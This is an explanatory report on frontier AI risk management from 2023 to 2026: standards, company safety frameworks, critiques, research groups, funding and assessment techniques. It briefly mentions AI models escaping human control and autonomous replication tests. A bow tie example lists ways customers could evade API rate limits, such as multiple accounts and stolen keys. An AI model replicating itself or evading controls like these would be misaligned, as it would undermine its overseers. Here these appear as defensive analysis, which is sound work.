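# The research community for frontier AI risk management, 2023 to 2026

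## What does established risk management require, and what did AI developers do in 2023?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in 2023 included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Researchers inside and outside the companies worried that later models might help people build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, or might escape human control. From that year on, a small network of think tanks, nonprofits and university centres urged developers to manage these dangers as aviation, nuclear power and finance manage theirs. The field that grew out of their work is called frontier AI risk management. Much of its vocabulary comes from those older industries, and many of its arguments concern their practice of setting an acceptable level of risk before measuring the actual risk.

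### The risk-management cycle

In safety work, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a hundred people once a century have the same expected toll. The general international standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts the harm-based definition first for AI because the main aim is to protect people.

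ISO 31000 is guidance, and organisations cannot be certified for following it. Its value lies in the order of its steps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson that found much the same order in most industries.

Take a cold store that chills food with ammonia, a toxic gas. (The figures below are imaginary, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

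The owner begins by setting the scope and criteria. The scope is this building and the people who work in it. The criterion is that ammonia leaks, from all causes together, may kill at most one worker in 10,000 years of operation. The owner has to set this limit before estimating the risk, because an owner who already has the estimate can find a reason to put the limit just above it.

Next, the owner walks the site, asks the staff and reads accident reports from similar stores to identify what could go wrong. A forklift could hit an exposed pipe, the pipe could corrode, or a seal could fail during maintenance.

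The next step is analysis. Suppose a forklift hits the pipe once every 20 years, one hit in ten breaks it, and one break in ten kills somebody. Multiplying these gives one death every 2,000 years, or five every 10,000 years. Corrosion and bad seals together add one more death every 10,000 years, for a total of six.

Evaluation means comparing the estimated six with the permitted one. ISO keeps it separate from analysis because the analyst supplies an estimate, and somebody with authority has to decide what to do about it.

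The next step is treatment. The owner could close the store, switch to another coolant, make leaks rarer, make them less deadly, buy insurance, or knowingly accept the risk. Insurance compensates the family but doesn't prevent deaths, and Ziosi and colleagues exclude that kind of option from what they call mitigation. A steel barrier that stops nine in ten hits cuts the forklift's share from five deaths per 10,000 years to 0.5. The total is now 1.5, which is still above the limit. Adding a gas alarm that halves the chance of a death in any leak lowers the total to 0.75, which is below the limit, so the owner can run the store. The risk that remains after treatment is called the residual risk, and ISO wants the people in charge to know how large it is and keep a record of it.

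The last step is monitoring. The owner has someone inspect the barrier, test the alarm and log every forklift strike. Two strikes in the first year would suggest that the estimate of "once in 20 years" was wrong, and the owner would go back to the analysis. Treatment can also create new dangers, for instance if the barrier narrows an escape route, so the owner has to keep repeating the cycle.

### Why the limit usually comes from a regulator

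Risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation or a society will accept. ISO lets each organisation set its own, which works well enough when a firm risks only its own money. But the cold store's owner collects the profit while the workers breathe the ammonia, so an owner who sets the limit alone may accept too much risk to them. Where other people bear the harm, a public body commonly sets the limit. Campos and colleagues, at the French nonprofit SaferAI, want regulators to do so for AI through democratically legitimate processes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), likewise calls regulators the most legitimate actors for the job.

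Both papers cite aviation as an example. US law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is the latest revision of the binding rule for large aeroplanes. The rule sets a qualitative standard. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would typically kill several people and destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

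The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), limits how likely a failure may be, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. A major failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability of about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is one in ten million for a hazardous condition, which might kill a few people, and one in a billion for a catastrophic one.

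One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion flight hours, but a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 90 million hours in 30 years. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have roughly a 9% chance of occurring. This fits the FAA's aim that such a failure should never occur in the entire life of all aircraft of a type.

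The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working on the supersonic airliner Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. They guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they decided that such faults should cause no more than one per ten million hours. Because checking the combined rate of every possible fault was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

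So the limit applies to each failure condition separately. A hundred conditions at the limit would together allow one catastrophe per ten million hours, or one in about 1,140 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues present the billion-hour figure as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, which is less precise than the FAA's own account. FAA guidance states that these values are not accident-rate goals, and a manufacturer that meets them on paper can still fail if experience indicates that the fault can happen. This imprecision matters little to the argument about AI, because a public authority still set in advance how rare a catastrophe has to be and requires evidence from manufacturers.

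### What AI developers had in 2023

For much of 2023, the developers of frontier models relied on red-teaming and tests for dangerous abilities. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a model or try to coax harmful behaviour out of it. In tests for dangerous abilities, evaluators give the model tasks that it could complete only if it had those abilities. ARC Evals specialised in testing for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to gather resources and keep itself running without human help. In July 2023, several companies, including Anthropic, also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. But developers mostly had no published rules for what they would have to do if a test gave a worrying result.

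Safety frameworks were meant to fill that gap. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Anthropic (2023) put the first one, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, into effect on 19 September, with advice from ARC Evals. The policy covers catastrophes that a model directly causes and that could not happen without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

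Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a world of search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks that test autonomous replication. Anthropic would also treat a model as level 3 if extra training or better tools could bring it to that level for less than 1% of the original training cost. The company ruled out the excuse that rival language models were just as dangerous, because accepting it would invite a race to the bottom.

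Each level requires its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security that made criminals unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that states could overcome only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, it would need strong misuse controls and intensive testing by expert red teams. Anthropic promised to pause if the model's abilities advanced faster than the safeguards. It conceded that the scheme had an element of "building the airplane while flying it". It left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training any level 3 model.

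Under this approach, a company commits to specific safeguards if a model shows a specific ability. The company has to name the warning sign, keep testing for it, and have the response ready, but it does not have to predict when a model will become dangerous. Outsiders can then hold the company to its commitment.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of danger, both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. The score after safeguards is close to the idea of residual risk, but is expressed in words rather than probabilities. Google DeepMind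 published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and in May of that year companies at the AI summit in Seoul promised to write their own frameworks.

### Two kinds of threshold

The warning signs in these policies are capability thresholds. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is closer to what the AI literature calls a risk threshold.

| | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A level of model ability that triggers set safeguards or a halt | A stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm |
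| Example | A model succeeds on 50% of Anthropic's autonomy tasks | At most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure |
| What has to be known | The model's test results | How probable the harm is in the outside world |

Campos and colleagues give the second example to illustrate the form such a limit could take. A risk threshold is one way to write down a risk tolerance.

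A capability threshold is much easier to use than a risk threshold. A company can run the autonomy tasks now and count the successes, whereas Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable. But nobody can tell from a test score alone how much danger it represents. Whoever sets the threshold at 50%, rather than 20% or 80%, has some view of how likely harm is at that level and how much harm is bearable, and the company can publish the number without that view. To get from one kind of threshold to the other, somebody has to trace the path from ability to harm and estimate each step, as the cold store's owner did with the forklift. Nuclear engineers do this on a large scale and call it probabilistic risk assessment.

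### The complaint

On 25 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) criticised the whole approach. simeon_c is Siméon Campos of SaferAI, later the first author of the group's framework paper. Campos called the approach "a nice attempt at committing to specific practices", but argued that it lacked core parts of basic risk management and gave a rosy picture of the dangers. He said the policies left their thresholds vague, did not quantify the risk, and had no process for finding dangers that nobody had thought of yet.

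Security against theft was the clearest example. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards would make a state spend heavily to steal a model, so a determined state might still succeed. Campos wanted risk experts and forecasters to estimate how likely that was in a given year and what would follow, and to publish the result. In the terms of ISO 31000, Anthropic had described a treatment but did not state the residual risk.

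Supporters of the policies made fairly modest claims for them. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by an advocate who had helped refine the idea, argues that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduce risk meaningfully, because they create urgency around key safeguards and make a pause more likely if those safeguards are late. It also says that voluntary policies can't replace regulation. Much of this is compatible with what Campos wrote. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a promise without a stated risk tolerance is a useful first step or misleads people.

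The criticism that AI developers ignored other industries is somewhat overstated, since Anthropic borrowed from biosafety. Biosafety levels match precautions to a class of hazard. Anthropic adopted that structure and specified a severity, thousands of deaths, but set no limit on probability. It also promised to hold back level 3 models until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. However, finding nothing in a few weeks of red-teaming does not show that the probability is as low as one in a million, or even one in a thousand.

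Later studies made the same criticism more carefully. Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with risky applications only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, which they called a very vague threshold. Campos and colleagues observed in 2025 that company policies generally neither built on nor referred to the risk-management literature, and that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance.

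A developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. Campos and colleagues argue that developers without a written risk tolerance set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot infer the tolerance from those safeguards. They worry that as models become more capable, each new one will carry a little more risk than the last, and that without a fixed limit developers will never reach a point where they have to stop.

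## Which groups took up the subject, and who works with whom?

Siméon Campos, who accused AI developers of doing risk management wrong, came to the subject from AI safety. According to the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, he worked on large language models and co-founded EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that has trained hundreds of students in AI safety. Others came from corporate risk management, law, or the committees that write technical standards. Few people work on the subject. GovAI, probably the largest group, ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, and risk management was one of its six research areas.

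### GovAI and its neighbour in Oxford

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI succeeded two smaller research groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017. It left the University of Oxford in 2021 and moved its main office to London in April 2025. Ben Garfinkel, who has a doctorate in international relations, directs it.

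According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. It also set up a risk management team under Jonas Freund, who had co-written its 2024 paper on risk thresholds under the name Jonas Schuett. The team mainly studies how companies govern themselves. In one project, GovAI researchers worked out how outsiders could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In another, they raised concerns about policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model.

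GovAI also trains people for the field. In 2025 it received about 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and took more than 70 fellows. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Some of them work for the governments and companies that GovAI advises.

Oxford still has the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager, who leads it, is also GovAI's international governance lead. Marta Ziosi, first author on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, runs its work on best practices. The staff list on the initiative's *Robert Trager* page includes Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher, and Henry de Zoete, who used to advise the British prime minister on AI. The initiative has brought people together to work on frontier AI risk management, most visibly for Ziosi's paper.

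### Two French groups with a common origin

Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit in France, and now sits on its board. Its managing director is Henry Papadatos, who did technical AI research before joining. According to the OECD's *Henry Papadatos*, he led the creation of SaferAI's ratings, which score leading developers on how well they manage risk. SaferAI also writes complete risk-management frameworks and helped the Emirati company G42 with its safety framework. Campos has also represented the group's views in standards work. The OECD's *Siméon Campos* lists him as a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European standards bodies.

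Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, is the clearest example of someone who came from corporate risk management. TRENDS Group's *Malcolm Murray* describes him as the former chief of research for enterprise risk management and internal audit at Gartner, a business research company. The Org's *Malcolm Murray* dates his departure to August 2023. He then spent a year as a GovAI research affiliate, developing risk-assessment tools for frontier AI, and joined SaferAI in September 2024. Murray is also a "superforecaster", a title that the company Good Judgment gives to people with very accurate records in predicting world events. In 2023, Campos had called for both risk experts and forecasters like him to quantify the danger.

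The other French group, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), also grew out of EffiSciences. CeSIA cites two years of experience recruiting and training people at EffiSciences on its Manifund fundraising page. *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026) gives 2024 as the centre's founding year. Segerie co-founded the centre and, as executive director, leads a team of seven in Paris.

CeSIA does some of the same work as the other groups. In its launch announcement, it described research on how to test the systems that monitor AI models, and advice to the French government on setting up a national evaluation lab. But it puts much more effort into public opinion. It advised French YouTubers, one of whom made a video that reached three million views. Segerie also initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to Segerie, 12 Nobel laureates endorsed the call and campaigners presented it at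 the United Nations.

CeSIA's recruitment post *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026) cites a poll the group commissioned from the firm OpinionWay, in which 42% of French respondents wanted to pause AI development or slow it significantly and 8% wanted to accelerate it. CeSIA argues that campaigners have made too little use of the gap between what citizens want and what institutions do. The poll can show that people are uneasy about AI, but it doesn't help a developer or regulator estimate how likely a given catastrophe is.

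### Berkeley and the standards writers

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, is older than the other groups and has a wider remit. The Hewlett Foundation paid for its launch in November 2014. Much of its work is unrelated to frontier AI, such as training students to protect charities and city governments from hackers. The center's AI Security Initiative started around 2018, according to its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*.

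The initiative specialises in standards profiles, which adapt a general standard to a particular kind of product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations of every kind. In 2023 a CLTC team led by Anthony Barrett published a profile of the framework for general-purpose models, with practices for finding, analysing and reducing their risks. Barrett's main interests include events with catastrophic consequences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*. Also in 2023, Jessica Newman, then the initiative's director, published a taxonomy of trustworthiness to accompany the NIST framework. Nada Madkour, who also specialises in standards, now lists herself as director.

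A smaller organisation, the AI Standards Lab, works on similar problems. Its researchers include Koen Holtman and Rokas Gipiškis. Gipiškis led a 2024 collection of measures for controlling AI risks.

### Different ways of putting pressure on developers

These groups agree that developers should manage risk more rigorously, but they differ over whom to persuade. GovAI works closely with the companies. In 2025 its researchers gave developers feedback on their safety frameworks, and that February it held a closed reception in Paris about the role of outsiders in improving such frameworks. SaferAI grades companies publicly. CLTC writes guidance that companies and agencies can use without contacting CLTC. CeSIA wants voters to demand more from governments.

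Advising companies, rating them publicly and writing standards each have drawbacks. An adviser may be able to correct a framework before the company publishes it, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the adviser changed. Anyone can dispute a public rating, but a rater who sees only published documents may reward a company for writing well. A standards profile can reach many organisations, but any of them can ignore it. The groups also combine these methods. SaferAI rates developers and has also advised one, and people from GovAI and CeSIA had formal roles in the EU's Code of Practice.

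The groups have worked together despite their differences. Freund and Trager worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to survey experts on thresholds for advanced AI, and found general agreement that several kinds of stakeholder should set the thresholds. Daniel Schiff, of Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab, joined GovAI researchers on a report about public attitudes to AI that drew on more than 200 surveys. Researchers from several groups took part in a 2026 workshop on risk modelling.

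### The "Open Problems" paper

The largest joint product is *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which the Oxford initiative published in February 2026. Ziosi and 28 colleagues wrote it, and they list 16 affiliations. Eight of the authors belong to the Oxford initiative, three to SaferAI and three to the AI Standards Lab, one of whom also works at Oxford. Schiff and CLTC's Madkour and Newman are also authors.

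Groups that had worked on narrower parts of the subject also contributed to the paper. Anna Wisakanto and Richard Mallah came from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), where Wisakanto had led work on adapting hazard-analysis methods from aerospace and nuclear power. Peter Slattery, of the MIT FutureTech research group, had led the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Amin Oueslati represented The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy.

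The paper's listed affiliations do not include GovAI or CeSIA. GovAI was still close to the project, because Trager holds a post there and two other authors, Murray and Brian Tse of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, are affiliates. No frontier developer is listed either, so the paper records what outside researchers consider unsolved. According to the paper, being listed does not necessarily mean agreeing with all of it.

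Ziosi and colleagues follow the risk-management cycle from planning through identification, analysis and evaluation to mitigation. They leave out monitoring, communication and record-keeping to keep the task manageable. For each stage, they describe what established standards require, what AI developers do now, and what makes the stage difficult to apply to frontier AI. They then list the open questions and name who should work on each one. They don't propose solutions because they think the people closest to each problem are better placed to find them.

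They also sort the questions by type of obstacle. Some questions lack a scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because AI practice conflicts with established risk management or strains its methods. For the rest, people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all.

One example of the lack of consensus is how to state the effectiveness of a safeguard that has little record of use. Engineers have long experience with gas alarms, so the owner of a cold store can reasonably estimate how often one will fail. Developers have used many AI safeguards only briefly, and some have no sustained record in real use. Ziosi and colleagues raise this question and assign it to developers' safety teams, outside evaluators and safety engineers from other industries. Until someone answers it, developers can't say with much confidence how far their safeguards reduce the risk.

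AI developers' practice conflicts most clearly with established safety practice in the criteria for accepting risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, safety engineers usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which do not directly account for circumstances outside the model, such as how many people are trying to misuse it. It is still an open question how to write acceptance criteria for AI that have a meaningful connection to harm.

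Researchers look to outside assessment to address poor implementation of risk management. Risk-management standards already call for independent review, but studies of early AI audits found that developers often chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, decided what to examine, and might be able to block publication of bad results. Researchers have proposed that regulators keep a list of approved auditors and rotate them, that a common fund pay for the audits, and that assessors have a legal right to publish critical findings. Nobody has settled how to enforce such rules.

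The three classes are not evenly spread across the cycle. The paper lists ten questions about planning, which covers setting the scope, objectives and limits. It classes five as conflicts with established practice, five as poor implementation, and none as a lack of scientific consensus. In risk analysis, where researchers have to measure a model's abilities and estimate harm, five of the eleven questions lack a consensus. If the classification is right, developers cannot blame immature science for all the delay in setting limits.

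Some of the labels are debatable. Developers often report how much risk a model adds compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model, which makes their results hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues class this problem as poor implementation, but it could equally be called a lack of consensus, since the companies do not agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues also warn against treating a short list of questions as a sign that an area is mature, because researchers may not have explored it enough to know what is missing.

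### How independent are these groups?

Researchers can have the same conflicts of interest that they worry about in auditors. Several of these groups take money from the same source, and people move between them and the companies and governments they study.

The shared funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its grants database lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, worth about $13 million in total. Open Philanthropy's other grants in this field are much smaller. It recommended $200,000 for CLTC's work on risk-management frameworks and AI standards (Open Philanthropy, *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, 2024). It also recommended $713,000 for related work at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2024). The AI Standards Lab received $200,000 as well, according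 to Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy.

These grants all come from a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which will tend to choose researchers who already take such risks seriously. The funder can therefore affect what the field concludes without putting pressure on anyone. When the groups agree that the risks deserve more attention, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate funders with different views.

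CLTC, which advises on managing the risks of frontier models, has also taken money from companies that build them. Google and Meta were among its supporters for 2023. Google pledged more than $20 million to the network of cybersecurity clinics that CLTC co-founded, and Meta helped sponsor a project on the future of digital security. Neither contribution was for the standards profiles.

GovAI avoids this problem. Its *Conflict of Interest* policy states that it does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations and will refuse any gift that might compromise its independence. The word "currently" leaves open taking company money later, and a group that hopes for such money might become cautious in advance.

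Jobs also link research groups with each other, with developers and with government, though less visibly than donations do. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed four affiliates who worked at Google DeepMind. The table lists some of the people who form these links.

| Person | Role in the research groups | Role elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and former director of GovAI, now an affiliate | Senior director at Google DeepMind |
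| Jade Leung | Helped to found and lead GovAI, now an affiliate | Formerly at OpenAI; now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and adviser to the prime minister |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Visiting fellow at the Oxford initiative | Worked on international policy at Anthropic in 2025 |
| Jide Alaga | Former research scholar at GovAI | Policy staff at METR, the successor to ARC Evals |
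| Michael Aird | Affiliate of GovAI | Head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI |

Researchers who might later apply for a job at a developer may soften their criticism of it. A group that gives a company private advice may also find it awkward to criticize the result publicly. GovAI reports that it gave companies feedback on their frameworks in 2025, but it does not name the companies or describe what they changed. Readers of its later research on those frameworks therefore cannot tell which ones its staff had commented on.

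GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules ask staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict. Those with a strong conflict should also not offer opinions that could bias the decision. When GovAI wrote the policy, Dafoe chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind. By November 2026 he was only an affiliate, and GovAI listed no current employee of an AI developer among its four directors. That removes the most obvious conflict, but a recusal rule can do little about a junior researcher's hopes for a next job.

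Close contact can also help, because few people understand both frontier models and risk management. GovAI argues that government bodies in particular are short of expertise, and it has lent staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD. A researcher who has seen how a company makes decisions may also know which promises would change its behaviour. A strict ban on staff moving between these organisations would leave many public bodies more dependent on what companies tell them.

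GovAI has criticised developers despite its close ties to them. In a 2024 paper, Koessler and colleagues criticised Google's promise about risky applications, even though GovAI's founder was already at Google DeepMind. This is evidence of independence, but outsiders cannot know which criticisms researchers decided not to publish.

More funders would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which itself argues that the field needs them. It offers to draw up lists of recommended grants for new funders. If they mostly follow its recommendations, the groups will have more donors, but Coefficient Giving will still have a large say in which groups get money.

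## What did the first studies take from aviation, nuclear power and finance?

GovAI had published four papers on what AI developers could borrow from other industries by October 2023, when Campos complained that developers neglected basic risk management. Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) wrote or co-wrote all four. The papers borrowed banks' way of dividing responsibility inside a company and several industries' ways of thinking through how an accident might happen, but hardly any of these industries' numbers. CLTC started from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework instead.

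### What experts agreed on in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

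On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements, and only 4.5% of the individual ratings expressed disagreement. About 98% of respondents wanted companies to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and the same share supported tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits of models, and red-teaming.

Most of the statements were easy to agree with. One was that a company should "take extensive measures" to assess risk, which could mean a week of work or a year. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement. Support was weaker for some of the more demanding statements, averaging 0.6 for not releasing a model much more capable than any existing one and 0.4, the lowest of all, for telling rival companies before a release.

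Staff of AI companies agreed with the statements more than the other groups did, which is surprising if one expects companies to resist new obligations. Their average rating was 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey had 25 respondents from companies and 13 from each of the other two groups, and the statistical test treated each person's dozens of answers as if they came from different people. The groups did not differ significantly on any single statement.

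Company staff were less keen on some measures that would restrain them. Their average score for pausing development when a model shows dangerous abilities was 1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else, and for notifying a government before a release it was 0.5, against 1.5 for academics. But they were the most willing to let researchers from rival companies examine a model before its release. With so few respondents, any of these gaps could be due to chance.

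One statement recommended enterprise risk management, an organisation-wide system for handling risks of every kind, and named ISO 31000 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as examples. About a quarter of respondents (25.5%) said they didn't know whether companies should adopt it, the highest share for any statement and about twice the share for a similarly worded statement about information security standards. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know the two frameworks, and concede that they should have explained the idea better. If they are right, many of the experts who advised on AI safety shared the unfamiliarity with risk management that Campos criticised in companies.

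The sample was purposive, meaning the researchers picked people for their knowledge rather than at random. They chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They acknowledge that the list probably favoured people they already knew and leaned towards specialists in AGI safety. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power.

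Thirty-three respondents let GovAI publish their names. They include GovAI's founder Allan Dafoe, Robert Trager, two people from GovAI's funder Open Philanthropy, and Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman, who led CLTC's work on standards. The survey is therefore good evidence of what this network believed in 2023, but it can't show that risk managers in other industries would have chosen the same practices.

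### How a survey was supposed to affect the law

Schuett and colleagues gave a simple account of how such research could matter. Companies experiment with ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge from the experiments, standards bodies turn them into standards, and legislators turn the standards into law. Schuett and colleagues meant their survey mainly to help best practices emerge, and they added that the steps often happen in parallel.

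Most industries call a practice "best" because firms have tried several and found that one works better. By May 2023, AI companies had some experience of red-teaming, but none of the leading developers appeared to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. The experts surveyed favoured all three, but could only say what they expected to work.

Participants at a workshop that GovAI held during the survey raised other obstacles, which expert agreement does little to remove. They pointed out that a company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same, and that cooperation between companies could break competition law. A company that writes down the risks it has found may also create evidence for a future lawsuit against it.

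### Choosing ten techniques

Nearly every respondent wanted companies to assess risks, but the survey did not cover how. In July, Koessler and Schuett (2023) addressed that question in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They began with IEC 31010, an international standard that describes popular risk assessment techniques, and looked for more in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They collected over 100 techniques in total, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

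Koessler and Schuett then dropped techniques that apply only to business risks and those that neglect rare disasters. They also dropped techniques for making sure that people perform routine tasks reliably, because they saw no routine task at an AI company that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. Finally, they dropped many techniques for predicting hardware failures. They noted that the last two kinds might become relevant later, for instance if employees had to supervise a dangerous AI system.

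They favoured the remaining techniques that can handle complicated interactions, combine the views of different specialists, or clarify future developments. They generally preferred describing risks to quantifying them, because they thought the probability of an AI catastrophe would be especially hard to estimate. The ten techniques they selected cover three stages of the risk-management cycle.

| Stage | Technique | What people do |
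|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Describe several plausible futures and look for the dangers in each |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Start from a bad outcome and keep asking how it might happen |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into classes and look for gaps |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw how events influence one another |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds |
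| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how one event would change the likelihood of others |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Map the causes, consequences and safeguards around one event |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Look for ways in which a whole system of safeguards could fail |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Answer a standard set of questions before routine decisions |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Place each risk on a grid, usually of likelihood and severity |

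Koessler and Schuett recommended three of these most strongly: sorting risks into classes, the Delphi technique, and risk matrices. In the Delphi technique, experts forecast separately, read one another's reasons without knowing who wrote them, and then revise their forecasts. A company could use it before training a model to estimate which dangerous abilities might appear. There is little evidence that it works over long periods. Koessler and Schuett found one relevant study, in which participants correctly predicted 14 of 18 possible developments in American mental health care over 30 years, but events that have never happened are harder to forecast.

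The first studies did not select fault trees or event trees, two techniques central to nuclear safety. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works. In 2017, Anthony Barrett, who was later at CLTC, and Seth Baum had proposed using both to study AI catastrophes.

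Koessler and Schuett thought the two trees might be too simple on their own. In a tree, each event either happens or doesn't, and causes lead in one direction only. For example, one company might shorten its safety tests to release a model early, a rival might shorten its own tests to keep up, and the first company might then cut further. A tree is poorly suited to showing that each company's haste is both a cause and an effect of the other's, or that the amount of testing is a matter of degree.

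The objection is sound, but it also applies to some of the techniques they kept. The fishbone method is arguably a special kind of fault tree, and a bow tie joins a fault tree to an event tree. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge this and list the simplicity of both techniques as a major limitation. Leaving out fault and event trees also had a drawback, because engineers use them to combine the probabilities of separate failures into an estimate for the whole accident. Koessler and Schuett wanted companies to attempt numerical estimates, for instance through the Delphi technique, but their review offers little help with combining them.

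### A bow tie for misuse

Bow tie analysis is named after the shape of its diagram. A team writes an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left, and its possible consequences on the right. It then adds safeguards, which risk managers call controls, on the left to prevent the event and on the right to limit the damage.

In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, a developer limits how many requests each customer can send to a model over the internet, and the unwanted event is that somebody gets round the limit. A customer might do this by opening many accounts, stealing other customers' access keys, or using one key on several devices at once. The controls on the left include stronger login checks, a limit for each internet address, and a cap on the number of devices per key.

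If these fail, the person could collect enough of the model's answers to train another model on them. On the right, the developer adds automatic alerts for unusual activity, has staff review suspicious cases, and suspends the accounts responsible.

The team can now follow each line and look for gaps. For example, checking the identity of new customers makes it harder to open many accounts, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key belongs to a genuine account. A more detailed version also shows what could defeat each control. A limit on requests from each internet address does little against somebody who sends them through hundreds of addresses, so the team would need another control.

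The method is quick and makes a team write down what each safeguard is for. But the diagram treats the lines as separate, so it would not show that an intruder in the login system could defeat several controls at once. It also doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Koessler and Schuett warn that companies may have to keep some finished diagrams secret, because they show an attacker where the gaps are.

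### Three lines of defence

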